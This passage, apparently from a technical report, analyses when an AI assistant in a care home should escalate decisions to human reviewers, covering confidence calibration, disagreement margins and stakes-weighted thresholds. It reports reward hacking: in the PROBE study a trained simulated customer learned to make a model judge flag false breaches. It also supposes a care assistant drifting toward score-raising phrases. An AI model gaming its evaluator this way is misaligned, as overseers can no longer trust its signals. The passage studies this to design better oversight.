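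The wording of the prompt that asks for a confidence score also affects the score. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent prompts moved 4.0% to 9.1% of the same answers across a threshold of 0.8. In a home with 1,000 requests a month, a similar effect would make 40 to 91 reviews depend on how a developer worded the prompt.

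### Letting the model choose when to ask

A designer can ask a model for a confidence score and use ordinary code to compare it with the threshold, but in many agents the model itself chooses whether to act or ask a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well models make this choice, using eight models from four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions in four tasks: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether raters would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model saw its own answer and chose whether to implement it or escalate.

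In most runs, the prompt included a hint whose accuracy was known, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the hint's accuracy and fitted a line to each model's escalation rate. A model's *implicit threshold* was the hint accuracy at which its line crossed 50%.

These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, whose fitted lines stayed above 50% even at perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, and GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. Under the care home's costs, GPT-5-nano's threshold would be almost exactly right, while GPT-5-mini would usually act on verdicts with 60% accuracy, at an average cost of 20 each. The figures are rough because a straight line fits some of the curves badly, but the differences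 between models are too large for that to matter much.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and used how often each model escalated to infer the accuracy it acted as if it had. This estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. They ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loans to 27 points too high on one group of comments.

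The researchers also tried to correct the models' choices. They told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold, and let them reason for longer. The table gives the share of choices that matched the best policy.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
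| Hint, costs and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it also reasoned at length. Fine-tuning worked much better. The worked answers used for training showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a review. After training, the model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases, even on the film task, which was not in the training data.

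Without the hint, its score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio. The model had made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then done the arithmetic correctly. Training had taught it to apply Chow's rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, and in a care home nobody can supply that figure for a new request. Moving the comparison into code would make the threshold explicit, but the confidence score could still be wrong.

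### Escalating nearly every dilemma

As a further check, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should save. Content filters blocked the two OpenAI models from this test. The other six escalated between 68% and 100% of the dilemmas, and the researchers regard these high rates as appropriate uncertainty.

Sending every dilemma to a person has the lowest expected cost, because even with the hint, the models matched the person's choice only 61% to 70% of the time. That is well below the care home's threshold of 0.9, and also below 0.75. But a trigger that fires on 98% of dilemmas doesn't help a reviewer decide which to look at first. The hint barely changed the escalation rates, so the models were probably reacting to the subject rather than to their chance of being right. A one-line rule that sends every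 life-or-death choice to a person would do the same job.

Whether such a trigger is useful depends on the rest of the workload. If ten of the home's 1,000 monthly requests are dilemmas and the model flags only those, ten reviews are manageable. But a Moral Machine scenario is obviously a dilemma, because somebody dies either way, while the fee reminder to a man widowed yesterday looks like routine administration. A model that reacts to the subject matter may well fail to flag it.

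The form of the question also affects how certain a model seems. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, with a coin flip as a third option. People chose the coin flip fairly often, but the models rarely did. Replacing it with "I need more information" made little difference. The models included Llama 3.3 70B, which escalated 97.7% of the Moral Machine dilemmas. The two sets of dilemmas differ, so the comparison is loose, but a model that escalates almost everything when a prompt asks about escalation may seem quite certain when indecision is just one of the possible answers.

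### Ignorance and division

On the Moral Machine, accuracy means matching one person's choice. People choose differently, so even a model with perfect knowledge of public opinion would get many cases wrong. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself and remains no matter how much information we have. For example, nobody can predict a fair coin flip with better than 50% accuracy. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it.

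A moral score of 0.5 can reflect missing facts or disagreement among careful reviewers. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to both the savings transfer and the daughter's request for a daily summary of her father's conversations. For the transfer, the model has no record of whether the resident had planned it for years, and a nurse who knows the family could settle the matter in a minute. For the summary, the model has all the facts, but half of all careful reviewers would allow it and half would not. Asking a nurse would produce one nurse's opinion, and the nurse on the next shift might well decide the opposite.

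The formula for fallible reviewers gives an odd result for the second request. If the standard of correctness is what another careful reviewer would decide, then q is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Confidence never falls that low, so under the formula the assistant should never ask. The formula treats the reviewer only as a better predictor. A home may also want a person to decide a divisive question because somebody should be answerable for the decision and because one ruling can settle similar requests later. Chow's rule leaves out these benefits, so the designer has to count them separately.

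The designer also has to decide whose judgment m predicts. If 60% of people accept an action, a single nurse chosen at random will accept it with probability 0.6, but a large panel voting by majority almost certainly will. The correct score is 0.6 in the first case and close to 1 in the second, so a threshold of 0.9 escalates the action in the first case and allows it in the second. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use the same split to distinguish predicting the majority verdict from predicting how much people disagree. A model that gives the 60% verdict with full confidence is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of the majority, but its score does not show that 40% of people disagree.

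Some disagreement among people can be resolved. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, analysed more than 250,000 human labels of the moral values that texts express, such as care or fairness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, trained annotators of tweets reached 0.71 on whether a text expressed care, while crowd workers labelling news reached 0.33. The two groups labelled different kinds of text, but training probably explains some of the gap, so clearer instructions might remove part of what looks like moral disagreement.

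Skorski and Landowska estimated each annotator's reliability and used it to work out how likely each label was to be correct, so they also avoided treating the majority label as the truth. By this measure, people on average missed 52.7% of the moral content and had a false alarm rate of 10.1%, while the three models missed 19.4% and had a false alarm rate of 16.1%. A person's label is therefore an imperfect standard for judging the model's confidence, though finding moral language in a text is a different task from deciding whether an action is acceptable.

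### Where people agree and where they split

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* introduced the Moral Dilemma Dataset for comparing models with people at different levels of human agreement. It contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers rewrote each post to hide its origin and kept only the 7.2% that a language model never identified as coming from the forum. They then sorted the dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size, from near-even splits in judgment to near-unanimity.

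*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports that models matched human opinion closely where people agreed, and less closely as agreement fell. Where people split almost evenly, the average gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for a panel of different models. For a 50–50 dilemma, a gap of 0.34 means that about 84% of the model's answers fell on one side, which was usually "acceptable". In the care home, a contested action could therefore get a high score, and a rule forbidding it would look mistaken.

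Dickerson and colleagues found a similar pattern in kidney allocation. The models nearly always matched people when one patient was better placed on every count, but often departed from the human majority when the considerations conflicted. Across 14 choices, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority. For individual models, the figure ranged from 0.24% to 6.19%.

Newer models may be worse in this respect. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, 132 people judged 20 dilemmas, and on 60% of the dilemmas between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule. For the GPT and Claude 4.5 models, at most 20% of the dilemmas fell in that range. By contrast, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) surveyed earlier models and found them more uncertain on ambiguous dilemmas. The newer models mostly leaned towards obeying the rule, whereas models leaned towards approval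 on the Reddit dilemmas, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the type of question. Twenty dilemmas is a small sample, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.1, are about a year old.

A designer who looks only at averages can miss this problem. Suppose 900 of the home's requests are clear, and the model has a confidence of 0.98 on them and is right 98% of the time. On the other 100, which are contested, its confidence is 0.92, but reviewers would uphold only 60 of its verdicts. Over all 1,000 requests, average confidence is 97.4% and accuracy is 94.2%, a gap few people would worry about. Yet all 100 contested requests pass the 0.9 threshold, and the 40 errors among them cost 2,000, while reviewing all 100 would have cost 500. The home should therefore measure calibration separately on contested cases, which requires several independent human judgments of each case.

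### Recalibrating the score

The simplest remedy is to replace each confidence score with the observed share of verdicts at that score that are right. If verdicts scored 0.95 are right 80% of the time, the code treats 0.95 as 0.80. This correction needs labelled cases, as do methods that set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It cannot help when the scores hardly vary, as with the Reddit moderation model, because nearly every verdict gets the same corrected score. It also fails when clear and contested cases share a score, unless the code can tell them apart some other way.

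*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a way to decide when a language model's content moderation label should go to a human. A second trained model uses the language model's reported confidence and other signals to estimate the probability that the label is correct. The system then compares this probability with a threshold based on the costs of errors and reviews, and either accepts the label or escalates it.

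Another way to correct overconfidence needs no training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score improved calibration by up to 26%. The care home assistant could do this by telling the model that a colleague had judged the message acceptable and asking how likely the colleague was to be right. The experiments covered six open-weight models on three benchmarks, and a correction for overconfidence about facts may not carry over to moral judgments.

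### Asking the same question several times

Another approach is to run the model repeatedly and use the share of identical answers as its confidence. This detects answers that change from run to run, but many wrong answers stay the same. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, agreement among three extra answers was the weakest of the signals tested. All three extra answers supported the original wrong answer in four of nine audited errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Claude Sonnet.

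*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found the same on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. In 28% of the cases, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tried them. Some of that consistency came from a bias toward certain answer positions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. It also shows that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so repeated sampling will probably be even less useful with models that reason by default.

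### Predicting how people would divide

For contested cases, the most promising remedy is to ask the model what share of people would accept the action. Ni and colleagues compared asking for the share with repeated sampling on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking for the share came closer to the real human split in 92.5% of matched comparisons, and in 98.3% when people were sharply divided. Sampling was better at the separate task of predicting the majority label.

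Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics, did worse on divisive items than similar models without that training, winning 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two types differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's prediction relied on everybody applying the guidelines in the same way, while the other model's reasoning took account of people's different backgrounds. A care home that gives its house rules to a reasoning model could get the same false impression of unanimity. Prompting the other models to reason step by step, though, generally improved their predictions.

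Training on human labels can help more than using a larger model. On divisive chatbot preferences, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human judgments had an average error of 0.094 in estimating the true share, against 0.180 for the best prompted language model. On divisive hate speech, the small model did worse, with an error of 0.246 against 0.170, so a home would have to test both.

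Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained language models on how far annotators agreed. Training on majority labels alone pushed the models' probabilities towards 0 and 1, and left a Llama model judging sarcasm with an average gap of 0.313 between its probabilities and the human split. Adding the annotators' level of agreement and a written rationale to the training target cut the gap to 0.134, and the full method reached 0.126 with slightly higher accuracy than before. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the disagreement in the data. The benefit carried over only partly to new tasks. A Qwen model trained on sentiment still had a gap of 0.301 on sarcasm, compared with 0.423 before any training.

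The evidence for moral judgments is mixed. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* steered models with sets of values, such as honesty or care, sampled according to how often people mentioned them on each topic. This cut the average gap from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on low-consensus dilemmas. But the values came from human explanations in the same dataset, so the improvement may be smaller on new kinds of dilemma.

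Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin. The models began to express indecision, but more than 60% of it was in cases where the person had decided, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had not. This is a hard test because one person's hesitation is difficult to predict. It still shows that a designer can raise a model's rate of indecision to a human level without matching the cases in which people are undecided.

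A home could ask for two numbers: the share of people who would accept the action given the known facts, and the chance that a missing fact would change the verdict. If the predicted share is near one half, the case would go to the manager, who can set a policy. If a missing fact is likely to change the verdict, the case would go to whoever is likely to know that fact, such as the nurse who has met the nephew. This proposal is an inference from the two kinds of uncertainty, and the home would need to test both numbers on its own cases before basing a threshold on them.

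## Setting how far apart the verdicts must be

A confidence threshold does not account for the rule checker's verdict, which is the default in the care home. The assistant therefore needs a threshold on the disagreement margin, D, which is the model's probability that the rule is wrong.

### How the margin relates to confidence

If the model and the rule give opposite verdicts, the rule is wrong whenever the model is right, so D equals the model's confidence. If they give the same verdict, the rule is wrong only when the model is wrong too, so D equals 1 minus the model's confidence.

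The table shows four messages that a rule forbids, and what two different triggers would do with them.

| m | Model's verdict | Confidence | D | Trigger: confidence below 0.9 | Trigger: D above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Forbid | 0.95 | 0.05 | No review | No review |
| 0.30 | Forbid | 0.70 | 0.30 | Review | No review |
| 0.55 | Permit | 0.55 | 0.55 | Review | No review |
| 0.97 | Permit | 0.97 | 0.97 | No review | Review |

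The two triggers treat the last two rows in opposite ways, and which trigger is right depends on the default verdict. If the learned model's verdict is the default, both messages go out, with a 45% chance of a mistake at 0.55 and a 3% chance at 0.97, so the reviewer should see the first. If the rule's verdict is the default, the assistant blocks both messages, and the chance that the block is wrong is 55% for the first and 97% for the second. A confidence trigger would then send the reviewer the first message and leave the second blocked without anyone knowing.

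D is the right quantity for the care home, but 0.9 is probably the wrong threshold. With the losses used for Chow's rule, 5 for a review and 50 for an error, reviewing a rule's verdict has a lower expected loss than accepting it whenever D is above 0.1. The messages at 0.55 and 0.30 therefore both warrant review, even though the model agrees with the rule on the second. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if reviewers have very little time or the scores are too unreliable to act on.

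D can be misleading when the stricter verdict is the default. For example, if the rules permit a savings transfer and the model scores it at 0.05, D is 0.95. That is the chance that the default is wrong if the rule prevails. But if the stricter verdict prevails, the transfer is held, and the chance that holding it is wrong is only 5%.

### Query by committee

The idea of asking a person about disagreements comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing which examples a person should label. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training several models on the same data and asking a person to label an input that half of the models label positive and half negative.

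Their simplest illustration is a guessing game in which the learner has to find a number between 0 and 1 and is told only whether each guess is too high or too low. A guess in the middle of the remaining interval halves it, which yields one bit of information. Random guesses increasingly fall outside the interval, where they yield no information. The committee members' estimates are scattered across the interval, so an input that splits them evenly tends to lie near the middle. The learner's error falls exponentially with the number of questions chosen this way, but only roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random ones.

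Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a committee of two that asks for a label only when its predictions differ, which is very close to the care home's trigger. They also showed that a question can provide information without making predictions more accurate. If a learner has to find two numbers, it can gain a full bit from each question about the first while its errors on the second never shrink. Similarly, a home that sent its nurses only late messages would perfect its evening rule but learn nothing about transfers. Query by committee avoids this by picking its questions from the ordinary stream of cases.

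The theory assumes that every question has one correct, noise-free answer, which describes moral judgment poorly. The committee's members also learn from each answer, while a rule checker changes only when somebody edits it.

*Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) is a better guide to the size of the margin. Its method, Co-Testing, compares learners that use different features of the same case, and has two ways of choosing among their disagreements. The aggressive version picks the case in which even the less confident learner is highly confident, which suits problems with little noise. The conservative version picks a case in which the learners are about equally confident. It suits noisy problems, where the aggressive version may select mostly noisy cases.

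A threshold of 0.9 on D is aggressive. In a care home, some of the largest margins will come from a wrong date in a record or a phrase that the model weights too heavily. A checker that returns only permit or forbid can't use the conservative version, because it gives no confidence score to compare with the model's.

### A separate margin for each direction

Nothing requires the same margin for blocked actions and allowed ones. With a margin t_F for rules that forbid and t_P for rules that permit, the assistant escalates a case if

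the rule forbids and m > t_F, or the rule permits and 1 − m > t_P.

Suppose t_F is 0.9 and t_P is 0.6. The late message, with a score of 0.95, goes to a nurse. The savings transfer also goes to a person if the model scores it at 0.3, because D is then 0.7. With a single margin of 0.9, the transfer would have gone through without human review.

One reason to set separate margins is that the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Another is that the rules may permit far more requests than they forbid, which can favour the opposite adjustment. If the rules permit 950 of the home's 1,000 monthly requests, and the model wrongly objects to 4% of those, it produces 38 needless reviews. The same error rate on the 50 forbidden requests produces two. The model may also be biased towards obeying rules or towards approving actions, in which case equal margins would send one kind of disagreement to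 review more readily than the other.

There is little direct evidence that two thresholds work better than one. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, as a filter for harmful chatbot requests. Cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.90 sent 79 of 970 requests to a second automated check of the chatbot's answer. That check blocked 13 answers, six of them to safe requests, and using two cut-offs did not clearly work better than using one. The test applied both cut-offs to a single score and involved no rule checker, so the result is only loosely relevant to the care home. It is still a reason to start with one margin and split it when the home's records justify the change.

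### Rules that deserve different amounts of trust

D also treats every rule as equally reliable, but Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) found in *AskALCF* that which rule was applied mattered more than the model's confidence. AskALCF is a support system for users of Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputers. When its chatbot gives a poor answer, an ordered list of 28 rules (the rule tree) assigns a cause, such as missing documentation or a failed search. A model judge then independently searches the documentation and audits the assignment.

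The tree and the judge differed on 354 of 2,169 answers, or 16.3%. Among 98 answers that experts had labelled for development, only the judge was right on ten and only the tree was right on seven. A disagreement was therefore a good sign that one of them was wrong, but it didn't reliably show which one.

The researchers compared several policies for letting the judge override the tree. The table gives the share of final assignments that matched the experts'.

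| When the judge overrides the tree | Development set (99 answers) | Held-out set (45 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73% | 64% |
| Always | 80% | 71% |
| When its confidence is at least 0.8 | 77% | 67% |
| When a weak rule produced the tree's verdict | 81% | 71% |
| Weak rule, and confidence at least 0.7 | 82% | 71% |

The plain confidence threshold helped least. The judge's stated confidence reflected the kind and amount of evidence it had found, and was often highest when the judge already agreed with the tree. This explanation is more persuasive than the percentages, because the gap between 67% and 71% on the held-out answers is only two answers.

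A weak rule here is one that infers a cause from missing or thin evidence, when the judge can look for that evidence itself. The deployed policy lets the judge override seven classes of weak rule and records the judge's other disagreements for human review. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues concede that their data do not show this policy to be more accurate than always accepting the judge's verdict. They preferred it because people can inspect the seven conditions and predict what the system will do if the judge gets worse.

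A care home could grade its rules in the same way. A rule that blocks a message because no family consent is on file relies on a missing record, and the family may have signed a form that nobody filed. That rule should have a lower margin than one that blocks a transfer because of a fraud flag.

Past reviews can put numbers on this. Suppose reviewers uphold one rule 70% of the time and another 99% of the time, and the model gives D = 0.97 against each. Suppose also that the model's errors are independent of the rules' errors, and that its score starts from even odds. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that each verdict is wrong:

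- First rule: (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.97 / 0.03) ≈ 13.9, a probability of 93%.
- Second rule: (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.97 / 0.03) ≈ 0.33, a probability of 25%.

The two verdicts are probably not independent, especially if the model is prompted with the house rules. The rate at which reviewers uphold each rule must also come from a random sample of that rule's verdicts, because escalated cases are the most likely to be wrong.

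### Several models, and several runs

A designer can replace the single learned model with a panel. *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* (1996) measured disagreement within a committee by *vote entropy*. For yes-or-no verdicts, where v is the share of models that vote yes, the entropy before any scaling for committee size is

−v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v).

It is 0 when the models are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split among five models gives 0.72.

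Averaging the panel's scores hides how much the models disagree. Five scores of 0.80 have the same mean as four scores of 0.99 and one of 0.04. In the second panel, the low score may be the only one that takes into account the sentence mentioning a bereavement. If a rule forbids an action and the whole panel approves it, the rule is more likely to be wrong than the panel. If the panel splits three to two, the case itself is probably hard, and the reviewer should know that before starting. Models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, though, so five approvals are much weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

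Running the same model several times is meant only to remove noise. In AskALCF, a rewording that preserved the meaning changed 9 of 171 assignments in one run and 11 in another, and only two answers changed both times. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a system that screens text for hidden instructions to AI agents. The system's model gave different verdicts on identical texts in 23 of 360 groups. A care home case near the margin could likewise reach a nurse on one run and not on the next.

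The assistant could escalate only if D exceeds the margin in at least two of three runs. If the runs are independent and D exceeds the margin in each with probability s, the chance of escalation is 3s² − 2s³. This lowers a 10% chance of a mistaken escalation to 2.8% and raises a 90% chance of a correct one to 97.2%, but leaves a 50% chance unchanged. The extra runs are worth doing only when the first score falls near the margin.

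### Acting only on confident answers

Some systems ignore a model's objection unless the model's confidence is very high. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which checks an agent's actions in tasks such as changing an airline booking. Before the agent alters a record, code checks the facts that can be verified from the records, such as dates and amounts. A model called Kev, similar to Jev, answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. A "no" counts only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less. In the care home example, the model's objection to a permitted action would count only if D were at least 0.95.

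A cut-off this strict makes sense when each action is checked against many questions. JevAct's designers asked for 12 to 20 questions per type of action. If each of 20 independent questions wrongly flagged 5% of sound actions, 64% of sound actions would be flagged at least once. At 0.5% per question, under 10% would be.

JevAct's cut-off varies by situation. When an agent is about to give up and transfer the customer to a person, a probability of 0.5 is enough for Kev to treat a required step as undone. The designers also dropped questions that drew a confident objection on more than 10% of an action's trial calls, which removed 17 of 86 airline questions. This filter cuts false alarms without needing labelled cases, but it would also remove a question about a rule that the agent routinely breaks.

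In a single trial on 50 airline tasks, an agent running GPT-4.1 completed 50% without JevAct and 72% with it. The completion rate was 68% with the code checks alone and 57.1% with Kev's questions alone, so most of the gain came from the code checks. Flagging every change once, whether right or wrong, left the rate at 50%. With a different agent model, however, random flags at the same rate helped as much as the real ones, presumably because the agent only needed a second attempt. Of 101 wrong actions in a labelled set, 42 failed none of the questions, so no cut-off would catch them.

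*AgentTrust* (2026) reports a cleaner gain from a security test in which a judge could make a rule's verdict on an agent's action stricter, but only when the judge was confident. On 630 actions, the judge raised accuracy from 95.4% to 98.3% and cut missed threats from 6.1% to 0.9%, with false alarms unchanged at 2.1%.

Neither system tests when to ask a human. JevAct returns a flagged action to the agent, at most twice, and then lets the next attempt through unchecked. In both systems, the model's verdict has no effect when its confidence is low. The reminder to the man widowed yesterday might well score 0.2, which gives a D of 0.8, and under JevAct's cut-off it would be sent. A home that wants nurses to catch such cases needs a lower margin than a system meant only to avoid interrupting its agent.

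### When the learned model causes the disagreement

A model judge can cause a rise in the number of large margins, which can look like evidence that the rules are failing. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *PROBE*, where they trained language models to pose as customers of a flight-booking agent and provoke breaches of its 20 policies. Code checked 16 of the policies, and a model judge helped check the other four, one of which required explicit confirmation before the agent changed a booking.

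As one of the simulated customers was trained, the judge went from flagging 133 breaches of this policy to flagging 302. A later check in code confirmed none of them. The training rewarded flagged breaches, so the simulated customer had learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly flagged. There was no such rise with a second training method.

Two annotators then labelled 208 examples from the four policies and agreed with each other almost perfectly, though both were co-authors. The judge matched their labels only 39.6% of the time. On a policy about mentioning premium options, 65% of its flags were right, and on the confirmation policy none were. Mishra and colleagues note that code can miss breaches that depend on meaning, but here the human labels supported the code.

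A care home assistant could drift the same way without anybody intending it. If its training rewards messages that reach families, and a high score sends a blocked message to a nurse who usually releases it, the assistant may learn to use phrases that raise the score. The home should track, for each rule, how often reviewers overturn the verdicts that the trigger sends them. If escalations rise while that share falls, the home should check the learned model first. The spread from 65% to zero is also a good reason to set a separate margin for each rule.

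### When a large disagreement is not worth reviewing

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, object to using the size of a disagreement at all. They studied which parts of a decision to send to a human when an AI system has already scored every part. In their account, the value of asking about one part is

b² · Var(h),

where h is whatever remains of the human's rating after the AI scores have predicted as much of it as they can, and b is how strongly that remainder affects the final outcome. If an AI system rates every paper's clarity exactly one point too high, the gap is large but a human rating adds nothing, because anyone can subtract the point. If it gives every paper nearly the same score while human ratings vary widely, the human has a lot to add.

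They tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, by predicting each paper's average reviewer score on a scale of 1 to 10. Language models rated ten aspects of each paper, and the method chose a few aspects on which to add human ratings. Predictions were off by about 0.70 points with GPT-5-mini's ratings alone and by about 0.48 with human ratings on all ten aspects. Adding human ratings on three well-chosen aspects did about as well as adding all ten. Choosing the two aspects with the largest predicted disagreement between AI and human gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than choosing two by the formula. Random choice gave errors 0.08 to 0.17 points larger than the formula in tests with two or three aspects, so choosing by disagreement was hardly better than choosing at random.

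The study used a language model to extract the human ratings from old reviews, and no reviewer took part. The formula produced the same three aspects for every paper (evidence, originality and significance), so a fixed list would have given the same result. The disagreement was between a model's rating and a person's, with no rule involved.

The objection still applies to part of the care home's workload. Suppose nurses release 98 of every 100 late messages that report a resident's safe return. The next one will have a large D, but the nurse's answer is almost certain, so by the formula it is hardly worth asking. That holds only if the system can act on its prediction. The care home assistant cannot, because the rule stands until a person overrides it, and without the review the daughter would not get the message. The nurse is supplying permission more than information, and the home could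 supply it once by adding an exception to the rule. A large margin is a reason to ask a person when the case is unfamiliar, but if it recurs with the same outcome, it is a reason to edit the rule.

The formula never selected ethics, because only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it and the human ratings on it hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend protecting such subjects by always having a person judge them, whatever the formula gives. Protecting ethics added one question per paper and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071 points. In a care home, the protected list might include any transfer of a resident's savings.

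### Combining several conditions

Since D misses some cases that deserve a person, a trigger can combine it with other tests. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, a benchmark for the safety of AI agents over long conversations, use a list of this kind to decide which results a person should label. Code checks what the agent did and model judges interpret it. A conversation goes to human review if any one of five conditions holds:

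- The judges reach materially different results.
- A judge's confidence falls below a set threshold.
- The code establishes what happened, but not whether the agent was justified in acting or refusing.
- Something went wrong during execution, and its bearing on the result is unclear.
- The evidence supports more than one plausible reading.

The reviewer receives a short packet with the disputed turns, the relevant policy, the state of the records before and after, and each judge's label and confidence. Showing the labels first may sway the reviewer. Tan and colleagues advise collecting the human judgment before revealing the AI's reasons.

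BLINDSPOT reviews conversations after they end, so its list of conditions would need changes before it could hold a live request. A care home version might escalate a request if D passes the margin for that rule, a panel of models splits, the checker returns Indeterminate, no rule covers the request, or the subject is on the protected list. BLINDSPOT's third condition corresponds to the fee reminder, where the rules establish that the fee is overdue but not whether to mention it today.

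Each added condition catches cases that the others miss, but also adds reviews. If three conditions apply to 2%, 3% and 4% of requests, the combined trigger escalates between 4% and 9% of requests, depending on how much the conditions overlap. The assistant should record which condition escalated each case, so that the home can drop a condition if reviewers almost never change the decisions it escalates.

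## Weighting a disagreement by what is at stake

Even with a separate margin for each rule, the trigger gives all mistakes under the same rule equal weight. To make serious mistakes count for more, the home has to assign each mistake a number for how bad it is.

### The stakes-weighted trigger

Let c be the loss from a review and C the *stakes weight*, which is the loss if the default verdict is wrong in the case at hand. The default is the rule's verdict, and D is the probability that it is wrong. Leaving the case alone therefore has an expected loss of D · C, while asking a reviewer who is always right costs c. The assistant should escalate when

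D · C > c, or D > c/C.

Suppose a review costs 5, wrongly permitting a savings transfer costs 1,000, and wrongly refusing one costs 20. If the rules permit the transfer, the threshold on D is 5/1,000 = 0.005. If a rule forbids it, the threshold is 5/20 = 0.25.

This is Chow's rule applied to D. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) states the rule with a cost of 1 for every error and a separate review cost, c(x), for each case x. On that scale, a review costs 0.005 for a permitted transfer and 0.25 for a blocked one.

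A threshold of 0.005 leads to reviews even where the two modules agree. If the model scores a permitted transfer at 0.99, D is only 0.01, but the expected loss is 10, twice the cost of a review. Few models' scores are reliable to half a percentage point, so in practice nearly every transfer would go to a person.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Now suppose the reviewer decides wrongly with probability e, and let C′ be the loss from the opposite error, which is overturning a default that was right. A review then costs c, plus e · D · C for the bad defaults that the reviewer upholds, plus e · (1 − D) · C′ for the good ones that the reviewer overturns. Escalation is better when D · C exceeds that sum, which rearranges to

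D > (c + eC′) / ((1 − e)C + eC′).

If both errors carry the same loss, E, this becomes D > e + c/E, the fallible-reviewer version of Chow's rule. The table shows the results when the losses differ. The entry for the late message is based on an assumed loss of 10 for wrongly sending it.

| Case | C | C′ | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer that the rules permit | 1,000 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
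| Transfer that a rule forbids | 20 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Late message that a rule forbids | 20 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The threshold for a blocked transfer rises so much because a review introduces the chance of releasing a transfer that the rule rightly stopped, which would cause a very large loss. At D = 0.25, leaving the block in place has an expected loss of 5, while a review has an expected loss of 42.75, of which 37.5 comes from this mistake. For a permitted transfer, the new mistake is holding a sound transfer, which has a loss of only 20. The threshold for the late message barely changes, so a high threshold is appropriate for blocked actions that would be dangerous if released, not for prohibitions in general.

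The formula assumes that reviewers err equally often in both directions. If they wrongly release with probability e₁ and wrongly uphold a block with probability e₂, the threshold for a blocked action is (c + e₁C′) / ((1 − e₂)C + e₁C′). Requiring two nurses to agree before releasing a transfer would double the cost of a review to 10. If their errors were independent, it would also cut e₁ from 0.05 to 0.0025 and raise e₂ to 0.0975. The threshold would then fall from 0.80 to 0.61, so more blocked transfers would be worth reviewing.

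### Scoring the stakes

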